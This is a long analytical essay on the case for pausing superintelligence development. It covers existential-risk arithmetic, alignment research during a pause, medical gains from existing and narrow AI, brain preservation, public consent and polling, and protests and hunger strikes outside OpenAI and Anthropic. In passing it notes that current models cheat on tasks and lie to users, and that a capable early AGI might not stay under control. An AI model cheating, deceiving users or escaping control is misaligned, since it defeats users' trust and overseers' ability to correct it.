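Superintelligence might protect humanity from other disasters, so waiting for it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese estimates that dangers whose risk accumulates over time, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war and climate change, add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. If a year of alignment research reduced existential risk by one percentage point, that reduction would be about 300 times larger than the risk added by waiting.

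New technologies are a greater threat. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones, for a total of about 8%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.08 percentage points a year, much less than McAleese's one point. It is also less than the yearly risk that would cancel the gain from Shapira's pause (about 0.5%) or Gloor's (about 0.2%).

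Some stages of AI development may be riskier than others. Bostrom warns that AI just short of AGI could help more people make bioweapons, and that a pause at that stage would prolong the danger. One response is to build superintelligence first, so that it can help with later risks. McAleese objects that this leaves less time for alignment, and would prefer to slow all dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. If that proved impossible, he thinks an extra year of delay might still reduce the total risk, but a delay of centuries probably wouldn't.

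### Can safety research catch up without stronger models?

*Why I'm not doing PauseAI* argues that researchers would never solve alignment during a pause, because without advanced systems to study they would have to do philosophy general enough to cover every conceivable AI. Someone working on alignment in the 1990s, for example, would not have chosen to study language models. A commenter replied that researchers had made useful conceptual progress before modern AI existed and could make much more, just as physicists worked out the mathematics of rockets before anyone flew to the Moon.

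PauseAI would allow some larger training runs if their safety could be assured. But people may need to study a stronger model before they can tell whether training one is safe. Scher and colleagues call relying on early AGI to do the alignment research an "irresponsible gamble". A system weak enough to be safe might not solve the problem, and a more capable one might not be under control.

Pause advocates have a better answer, which is that researchers could use the time to work on the faults of existing models. Users can still get around the safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. These problems should be much easier to solve than aligning a superintelligence, and researchers don't need a stronger model to work on them. This would give them plenty to do for the first few years of a pause, though their solutions might not carry over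 to superintelligence.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by waiting and by scaling it up. They consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned or exactly how far its interests differ from society's. The regulator can best guard against the worst case by limiting how much the technology can grow in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence comes in. A pause is then the right policy for as long as the evidence supports a limit of zero. This result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that making it safer never gets easier as it grows, whereas Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest once AGI exists.

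To show that safety research is catching up, researchers could develop a method on one model and test whether it works without adjustment on the next, stronger one. Outsiders would design the tests, and researchers would repeat the process for several generations in a row. The results would help measure the two things Gan says regulators most need to know: how much safety research reduces the danger, and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models. A pause would make some of this evidence harder to get, because there would be no new generation to test. Researchers could still develop methods on models from several years ago and try them on the strongest existing ones, but the step from those to superintelligence would remain untested.

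## Getting cures and scientific progress without superintelligence

How much people would lose by waiting depends partly on what they could have in the meantime. Suppose that other methods could deliver some amount N of B, the benefit in the now-or-never formula, without any risk of catastrophe. Never building is then worth the world's present value W plus N, so building now at a risk x is better only if

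(1 − x)(W + B) > W + N, or equivalently x < (B − N) / (W + B).

With W and B both at 100, the highest acceptable risk falls from 50% to 37.5% if N is 25, and to 25% if N is 50.

On the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares name three ways to save lives without superintelligence. Ordinary biomedical research can continue, and they see great promise in gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Narrow AI, which developers train for one kind of task, can speed up that research. Brain preservation might let future medicine revive people who die too soon. They conclude that the sick and dying have "a better chance of survival if humanity backs off from the brink". A pause would also let people keep the AI they already have.

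### What existing models can still do

PauseAI says almost all current AI models, and most future ones, would stay legal under its proposal. But "almost all" refers to the number of models, and people get much of the value from the few most capable ones. How much of AI's benefit a pause preserves therefore depends on when it starts.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good test case because it works through a diagnosis step by step, which narrow medical tools had not done. To test it, its developers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles, which they describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A doctor or an AI system has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and releases information on request.

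Microsoft published results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

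MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose models that anyone can buy, and directs how they ask questions and order tests. It raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, so most of the skill comes from the models themselves. A pause that began in 2026, or even in July 2025, would not have prevented the result, because *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had already reported accuracy of up to 85% on the same journal's cases in June 2025.

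But if governments had adopted PauseAI's limit in 2023, nobody could have trained the models of 2025. Microsoft could have built a similar system around GPT-4, but it would probably have been worse at diagnosis. Stop AI demands that governments destroy models at or above GPT-4's level, which would eliminate Microsoft's present system.

In mathematics, general models wrote the recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, and a pause that began in 2024 would probably have delayed them too. Pause advocates are right that people would keep everything AI can do now. But the same was true in 2023, when a pause would have meant giving up results that nobody had yet imagined. A pause today would also mean giving up results that nobody can foresee.

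Still, people have hardly begun to use the AI that already exists. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians working on simulated cases, and left out teams of specialists. EconoTimes notes that the scores don't show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans to test this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date. The system needs that hospital trial before it reaches patients, and the trial could go ahead during a pause.

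### Ordinary research and narrow AI

Drug companies also keep producing better medicines. The Japanese company Takeda, for example, developed zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, which covers the skin in scaly patches. In a phase 3 trial, the large final test that usually comes before approval, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on an older pill that blocks the same enzyme (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

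Other approvals arrive every month. News items alongside HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) report two from late September 2026, one for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a rare disease in which muscle turns to bone, and one for severe hair loss in adolescents. These gains put N clearly above zero, but they are far from cutting cancer deaths by 95%.

The best evidence for narrow AI in drug design is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease with a high death rate in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, by the drug's developers, reports that a predictive AI program first picked out an enzyme, TNIK, as a target. TNIK helps switch on the cells that produce scar tissue. A generative program then proposed molecules to block TNIK.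 *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the molecule had to bond to one particular point on the enzyme and fill a deep pocket there.

The team took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate ready for the last tests before human trials. That step usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient.

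The result is promising but far from conclusive. Each group had only about 18 patients, 12 weeks is a short time to study a chronic disease, and a few patients had liver problems or other side effects. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial, which it called the world's first for a drug that generative AI helped create. If so, no such drug has yet succeeded in a phase 3 trial, as zasocitinib has.

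Rentosertib also shows which stages of drug development take the most time. Suppose a drug usually takes four years, the middle of the normal range, to reach the candidate stage, and another eight to go through testing and approval.

| | Finding a candidate | Testing and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Narrow AI at rentosertib's speed | 1.5 years | 8 years | 9.5 years |
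| Instant discovery | None | 8 years | 8 years |

On these figures, narrow AI already saves most of the time that faster discovery could save on a single drug. An AI that found candidates instantly would save only another year and a half. To do much better, it would have to shorten testing or find drugs that narrow tools would miss.

### Amodei's virtual biologist

Amodei expects powerful AI to produce data as well as analyse it. He thinks critics who say AI can't produce more or better data misunderstand what he has in mind: "I am not talking about AI as merely a tool to analyze data." He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. On this view, biology's greatest shortage is of talented researchers, and only general AI can multiply them.

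AI's best-known success in biology is a narrow tool, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei cites it as a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Pause advocates can cite it too, since a pause would allow more tools like it. But someone has to see that a problem is worth solving before anyone can train a tool for it. Predicting protein shapes would not have revealed that a bacterial immune system could serve as a gene editor. If Amodei is right that a few such insights drive most progress in biology, narrow AI speeds up the work that contributes less.

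Narrow AI could bring much less medical progress than powerful AI. If it doubled the pace of medical research, a ten-year pause would bring 20 years' worth of progress at today's rate. Amodei expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years' worth in the same time or less. Since ten years' worth would happen anyway, narrow AI would add 10 years' worth and powerful AI would add 40 to 90, so narrow AI would add between a ninth and a quarter as much. This may overestimate narrow AI's contribution, because nobody has shown that it doubles the pace of medicine as a whole.

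One partial answer from critics is that a pause would leave today's general models available to scientists. A model that can prove theorems can also read the biological literature, suggest experiments and write analysis code, and laboratories could run many copies of it. How much this would add is unclear, because testing a biological idea usually requires an experiment, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof.

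The other answer is that governments could fund more unconventional researchers without any new AI. In Amodei's own account, discoveries come late because scientists often fail to support promising work for years, and he gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. But governments could not match the hundreds of millions of top scientists that Kelsey Piper imagined AI supplying, so this funding would make up only a small part of the difference.

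A narrow AI system expanded until it could plan a research programme, write its own software and direct a laboratory would no longer be narrow, and some of the same skills would be useful for building better AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to stay well away from anything that moves the world "even incrementally closer" to superintelligence, so they are less likely to allow an AI system the more of a biologist's job it takes over.

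### Trials, factories and access

Critics can still question how much a virtual biologist would achieve, since medicine needs more than ideas. Researchers have to test each drug on patients, factories have to make it, and health services have to deliver it.

Statistics support Amodei's claim that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a benefit half as large takes about four times as many patients to detect. A trial would need about 70 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the psoriasis trial, 36.5% against 13.9%. If the difference were a quarter as large, the trial would need about 900 in each group.

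Safety is harder to establish. Takeda's application rests on trials with nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive, far more than it would take to show that the drug works. If a drug causes liver failure in one person in a thousand, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one case, however good the drug is. Some harms also take years to appear, and a drug against ageing might need decades of follow-up.

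Amodei responds that intelligence can find ways around such limits over time. Better cell and animal models, or computer simulations, could predict what a drug will do in people and reduce the need for repeated trials. He thinks an effective drug might then take about a year from start to finish. This is possible, but a simulation good enough to replace a safety trial would need checking against results from many patients, and regulators would have to trust it.

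Of these limits, a cap on how many drugs can get through trials might make a delay less harmful, but slow trials alone would not. Rare diseases have few patients who can join trials, so ten times as many candidate drugs would not produce ten times as many approved ones. In that case, AI that only generates more candidates would add less than Amodei expects, and a pause would give up less.

Patients also need access to the treatments that already exist. Amodei says that new medical treatments generally reach patients, though he recognises that widespread access to future ones would be a challenge. Access is worse in poor countries, where most people waited much longer for COVID vaccines than people in rich countries did. Many deaths of young children are from pneumonia, diarrhoea or malaria, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Money, clinics and clean water would save many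 of these children during a pause. Superintelligence might help by making everything cheaper, but these deaths are weak evidence that medicine lacks discoveries.

### The dangers of narrow biology

The formula at the start assumed that N comes without risk, but it carries some risk. Chemists use AI to predict which molecules are poisonous and discard them, but someone else could use the same predictions to look for poisons. A model that helps researchers design a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy might also help them design a harmful one. This matters to people who worry about extinction because Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is high.

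A biological model could be dangerous even if it were far smaller than a frontier model, and PauseAI's treaty would not address this danger because it exempts narrow systems. But such a model does not pursue goals of its own, and a person would still have to make any weapon. Governments could therefore control who uses the riskiest models and check orders for synthetic DNA without stopping work on protein shapes or cancer scans.

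A small risk from narrow biology models would barely change the totals. With W at 100 and N at 25, a 1% chance that these models destroy everything would lower the value of not building superintelligence from 125 to 123.75. The models would still exist if superintelligence were built now, so the risk would remain unless superintelligence soon produced good defences.

### Preserving the dying

None of this saves someone who has a year to live. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation for such people, reasoning that an AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" restore a person whose brain is in good enough condition. No one has ever revived a person or any other mammal after brain preservation. The case for it rests on evidence about tissue and on ideas about where memories are stored.

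The most relevant experiment comes from Nectome, an American company. Future Timeline (2026) reports that Nectome preserved the fine structure of an entire pig brain after death, including the neurons and the synapses that connect them. It used low temperatures and aldehydes, chemicals that fix tissue in place. Nectome designed the procedure for use after a physician-assisted death, when doctors can begin at once. In *What’s the distinction between a pre-mortem process*, the company describes a live demonstration on a rat, whose samples outside laboratories helped examine. The person who observed the demonstration later recommended Nectome to investors.

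This shows that structure can survive, but not that the brain could work again. Aldehydes bind proteins together, so nobody could restart such a brain just by warming it. Other researchers have restored function in smaller pieces of tissue. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) report that the adult mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, regained function after they cooled it into a glass-like state that avoids ice crystals. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes whole worms that still showed learned behaviour after freezing and revival. But these worms have about 300 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 86 billion, and no independent group has repeated the experiment.

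There is better evidence that people can survive a complete halt in brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, with little effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche victims have also recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Memories of the last moments before preservation would probably be lost, since they seem to depend on ongoing activity. However, the surgical patients and avalanche victims were never chemically fixed, and their brains restarted by themselves.

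Neuroscientists are less dismissive of brain preservation than one might expect. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, and 70.5% agreed that connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections mainly maintain long-term memories, though they did not agree on which physical details matter. Their median estimate of the probability that a preserved brain's structure would still hold recoverable memories was about 40%. One of the paper's authors works for a foundation that promotes preservation, but the respondents' doubts suggest that they were not mostly enthusiasts.

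The chance of waking up must be lower than 40%, because the procedure has to go well, an organisation has to look after the brain for decades, and someone has to invent a way to revive it and want to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that preservation offers better odds than a "rogue superintelligence" would. That is true, but the comparison is too easy to win, because a rogue superintelligence offers no chance at all. A dying person would want to compare preservation with a superintelligence that might turn out safe. If AI arrived in time and had a 20% chance of killing everyone, that person would have up to an 80% chance of a cure, which preservation can't match. If the risk were 95%, even a 10% chance of revival would be better.

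Preservation could still reduce the losses from a pause. If everyone who died during the wait had a chance q of revival after a successful launch, the main loss in Bostrom's rule would shrink by a fraction q. At a 20% risk and the present death rate, the yearly reduction in risk needed to justify waiting would drop from about 0.54 percentage points to 0.48 if q were 10%, and to 0.29 if q were 40%.

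Those figures assume that everyone uses preservation, and hardly anyone does. If one dying person in a thousand chose preservation, the average would barely move even if the method worked perfectly. Nectome's procedure also requires a planned death, which many countries forbid and which accidents and heart attacks rule out. It could not restore memories that Alzheimer's disease had destroyed. Revival would probably require something close to superintelligence, so preservation suits a temporary pause. Under the permanent ban Stop AI wants, preserved people might never be revived.

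## Who may accept the risk for everyone

A dying person who would rather gamble on superintelligence than on brain preservation can't take that gamble alone, because everyone else would share the danger. Many critics separately object to building superintelligence now because nobody asked the people who would bear the risk. They think this objection holds even if the gamble has a positive expected value.

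On the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. A cancer patient who tries an experimental drug risks only her own life, so her consent is enough. If the drug had a 10% chance of killing everyone in her town, no doctor would think her consent was enough.

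### The aeroplane analogy

PauseAI's FAQ asks readers whether they would board a test flight of a new plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. "Right now, we're all boarding the AI plane," it adds. The 14% is AI researchers' mean estimate of the chance that superintelligence leads to a very bad outcome such as extinction. Their median estimate is 5%. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, so even the median is about 1.5 million times as high.

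The comparison has since reached mainstream news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has readers imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Axios says almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is wrong about drugs, because people with advanced cancer often accept treatments at least that dangerous.

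They accept such risks because they have something to gain, whereas a passenger on PauseAI's test flight gets nothing but the risk. A fairer version would, for example, take the passengers to a hospital that can cure a disease they all have, and many of them would board despite a 14% chance of crashing. By the now-or-never formula, that chance is worth taking if the cure adds more than about 16% to the value of the life each passenger already has.

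But a fair version of the plane analogy must also include passengers who can't refuse to board: people who feel well, people who would rather wait for a safer flight, and children. Anyone who distrusts an ordinary airline can stay at home. People can't opt out of the risks of AI in the same way, so some people's willingness to accept those risks doesn't justify imposing them on everyone else.

### From informed consent to a majority

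*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, and notes that the driver at least asks the passengers.

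The taxi is a poor test of whether consent matters, because it would be foolish to jump even if everyone agreed. A passenger with 40 years left would give up almost five months of life expectancy to save five minutes.

Häggström later discusses consent more carefully. In medicine, informed consent requires a doctor to explain the risks, benefits and alternatives to a patient who is free to refuse. Häggström doubts that this can work for engineering projects that affect whole populations. If every person had a veto, somebody would always use it, and the technological progress that has made the world richer would stop. Without a veto, some people face risks they never agreed to. He cites Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, who thinks a procedure shouldn't be called "informed consent" if individuals can't opt out.

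It would also be hard to inform anyone properly. According to PauseAI, AI safety researchers' estimates of the danger range from 2% to 97%. A surgeon with estimates that far apart couldn't tell a patient whether an operation was fairly safe or almost certain to kill her.

Häggström therefore gives up the medical standard and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would take elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters understood it. In 2026 he asked more specifically for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He thought demanding everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he found "a bit much".

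He doesn't say how large a solid majority is. At 60%, more than three billion people could still face a risk they had refused. Majorities often impose decisions on minorities, but the losers can usually campaign to reverse them later. Nobody could reverse an extinction, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority, as many constitutions do for amendments. But the majority would at least run the same risk as everyone else.

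People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Häggström borrows Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which someone would still let AI development continue. Aaronson set his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't give a figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. If this limit is a personal judgement, a company that goes ahead is applying its own limit to everyone. Häggström adds that 2% can't be the limit for each new model, because after 35 releases at that risk, extinction would be more likely than survival.

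Proof of safety would not fully answer his objection, either. He expects even a successful superintelligence to wreak havoc throughout the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust to do that to people without asking them.

### Risks that people already impose on one another

Häggström knows of one striking precedent for risking everything on the planet. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, though a report on the question called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in July 1945, and because it was secret, the rest of the world had no say.

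Governments routinely impose smaller risks without asking every resident, as when they set speed limits and license chemical plants. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that individuals do too. A commuter may run somebody over, and a person who stops to chat may pass on the flu. Decker concludes that the risk of killing other people can't settle the argument by itself, and that people have to discuss the probabilities.

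Häggström accepts that tiny risks need no permission, since even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. If GPT-5 had one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilisation, he wouldn't object. At one chance in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, and he isn't sure whether any benefit could justify that. He and Decker therefore agree that the size of the risk matters, but Häggström estimates that the present risk is more than 100,000 times higher than one in a million.

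The risks of driving and of frontier AI differ in more than size. Drivers endanger one another about equally, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected legislatures make the traffic laws and can change them. A few executives decide whether to train the next frontier model, and they may gain more from it than other people do. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who take part in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he treats the issue as outside the scope of his paper.

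A defender of the labs could reply that the labs aren't breaking any law. Elected governments have heard the warnings and could stop the work, but haven't. This gives the labs some democratic legitimacy in the United States, where about 4% of humanity lives, but much less elsewhere, because people in Nigeria or Indonesia would face the same danger and can't vote in American elections.

Even American voters have hardly considered the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" may be too harsh, since people might not know what they could do about the risk. Either way, this level of attention is far from the election campaign Häggström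 has in mind. According to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which might at least bring the question before Congress.

### People who would die during a pause

A pause also affects people who didn't choose it. About 62 million people die each year, and a treaty would delay treatments that might have saved some of them. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, burden industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. If it were always wrong to expose people to danger without their consent, both building superintelligence and pausing would be wrong.

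One answer is that a pause leaves people with diseases they already have, whereas a failed superintelligence would kill healthy people too. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. A surgeon may not take a kidney from a passer-by, even to save a patient who will die without one. The answer depends on this distinction, which someone who counts every death alike will reject. Pause advocates can add that voters who regret a pause can end it, though too late for some of the sick. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the sick have better options than superintelligence, but this depends on their forecast that superintelligence would kill the sick too.

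Bostrom reckons that the old, the sick and the poor lose most from waiting. He considers whether the poor might be an exception, because poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years among people now alive is much smaller, but it still exists. A global vote could therefore let people with long and comfortable lives ahead of them outvote those who can't wait.

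In the United States, though, older and poorer people don't seem to be the ones in a hurry for advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released. Opponents of developing superhuman AI under current conditions tended to be older (45% were 55 or over), and supporters tended to be younger (39% were under 35). An immediate pause was the second most popular policy option in households earning less than $50,000 a year, but it did not make the top three in richer households.

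Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that what people want may differ from what would be good for them. Groups may disagree about how risky AI is, old people may put their grandchildren first, and some people may misunderstand their own interests. His claim about what would be good for them can still be true in these cases. But consent depends on what people decide, and a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would be good for her.

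### What people say about the trade

Noetel's 2025 survey of 933 Australians comes closest to asking people about the gamble. Noetel paraphrases the questions and uses the results to argue for regulation. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For someone with 40 years left, accepting would add more than 19 years to life expectancy even if the catastrophe killed everyone. People who refuse must care about more than their own lifespans, or doubt that the benefits would arrive. The result supports Häggström's suspicion that many people would reject Bostrom's kind of bargain outright, but it also suggests that a substantial share would accept some risk.

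Waiting was more popular. 80% of respondents would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, or about 2.2 years per percentage point. A majority also supported delays of 50 years. If a 50-year delay achieved the same reduction, that would be 11 years per point, slightly more than in the trade Barnett rejects. But the question, as Noetel describes it, doesn't mention anyone dying during the delay. Barnett estimates that 680 million people would die in ten years, and respondents might have answered differently if they had heard that figure.

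Noetel also found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That is easy to agree with when nobody mentions what it would require, and some respondents may have been thinking of everyday AI products.

The American poll ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Pollsters described superhuman AI as systems that significantly outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it (30%) or that developers should first confirm that it is safe and controllable. Only 16% were content for development to continue under current conditions.

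Most people found the benefits attractive. For superhuman AI, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it, while 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to. For AI that matches skilled human experts, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason. Many Americans seem to want the cures but want proof of safety first, which is close to PauseAI's position.

The campaigners' summaries make public opinion look more settled than it is. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Respondents rated each policy separately, and the two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both slow development and a pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in its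 press release that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were undecided or content to leave the matter to normal business.

Better-informed voters might be even warier. The pollsters tested respondents' knowledge of current AI, and 79% of high scorers considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Yet 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. A sample of 2,000 can't include many such people, and they may have been less worried before they entered the field.

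Other polls show growing unease but give less evidence about whether people would accept the gamble. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians to weigh AI's potential benefits against its risks to society. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, but the question covered AI in general, including deepfakes and job losses. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely American voters in February about pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI, but someone could back oversight and still want superintelligence soon. All these surveys come from two rich countries, so they can't show what most of the world would accept.

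### A ban until the public agrees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, or about one person in 60,000 worldwide.

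Both conditions have to hold, so a system that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal if the public still didn't want it. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which fits the first condition but leaves out the second, on consent. The statement doesn't specify how strong the support must be, who would measure it or whether it has to come from the whole world. Aguirre complained that AI developers had not asked humanity. He said that his institute had, and that people found the companies' path unacceptable, but the institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

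Using AI doesn't mean agreeing to the risks of building superhuman AI. In the American poll, 46% used AI tools at least once a week. Only 27% of the people who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions had never used such tools, so most opponents had tried them. A woman who subscribes to a chatbot to correct her letters has chosen a product. Her subscription may help pay for the next model, but she hasn't agreed to whatever the company builds with the money. She can cancel it, but that wouldn't protect her, because a catastrophe would kill people whether or not they used chatbots.

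## The protests and hunger strikes outside the labs

Since 2025, people who object that they were never consulted about AI have protested outside the companies' offices. Some demanded that a company stop regardless of what its rivals did, while others asked only for a promise that it would stop if all its rivals did too.

### The chained doors at OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. He and others then sat in front of the doors until police arrived and detained several of them. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Reichstadter's co-founder Sam Kirchner said through a bullhorn that a company shouldn't exist if it was trying to build something it admitted could kill everyone.

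Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. In law, necessity can excuse a minor offence that prevents a much greater harm, usually only if the harm is imminent and the offender had no reasonable lawful alternative. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years and joined the blockade, said there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. For someone who believes that, the harm is great enough, but the offence must also prevent it. The protesters chained the doors on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, and even on a weekday a locked lobby would not have stopped a training run in a distant data centre.

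The blockade makes more sense as a way to get a jury trial. Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanours over a series of protests at OpenAI. The three readily admitted that they had obstructed the company's business, and wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served OpenAI's Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers tried to have it thrown out, and a judge left the decision to the trial judge. The court later postponed the trial to 29 January 2026. Police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again in early December, for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away.

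### Thirty days outside Anthropic

Between the blockade and that arrest, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. He was 45 and had run a jewellery business in Florida. He had fasted once before, for 14 days in 2022, to make the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency.

The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* gives the most precise account of how the fast began, because its reporters spent time with him during it. He ate chicken and pasta for dinner on 31 August 2025, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's offices on 1 September, and from then on took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Some reports imply that he started on 2 September, which *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) gives as the day he delivered a letter for Dario Amodei.

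The letter asked Amodei to stop developing advanced AI and do everything in his power to end the global race. If Amodei refused, Reichstadter wanted him to explain face to face why he felt he had the right to put society in danger, which is the objection about consent. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," he told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

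Anthropic could answer the demand to stop by saying that its rivals would carry on. Reichstadter partly anticipated this by also asking the company to use its resources to bring about international negotiations. His request for an explanation is harder to refuse on those grounds, because talking to him would not give competitors a lead. Amodei could still have had other reasons to decline, such as a concern that meeting one hunger striker might encourage others.

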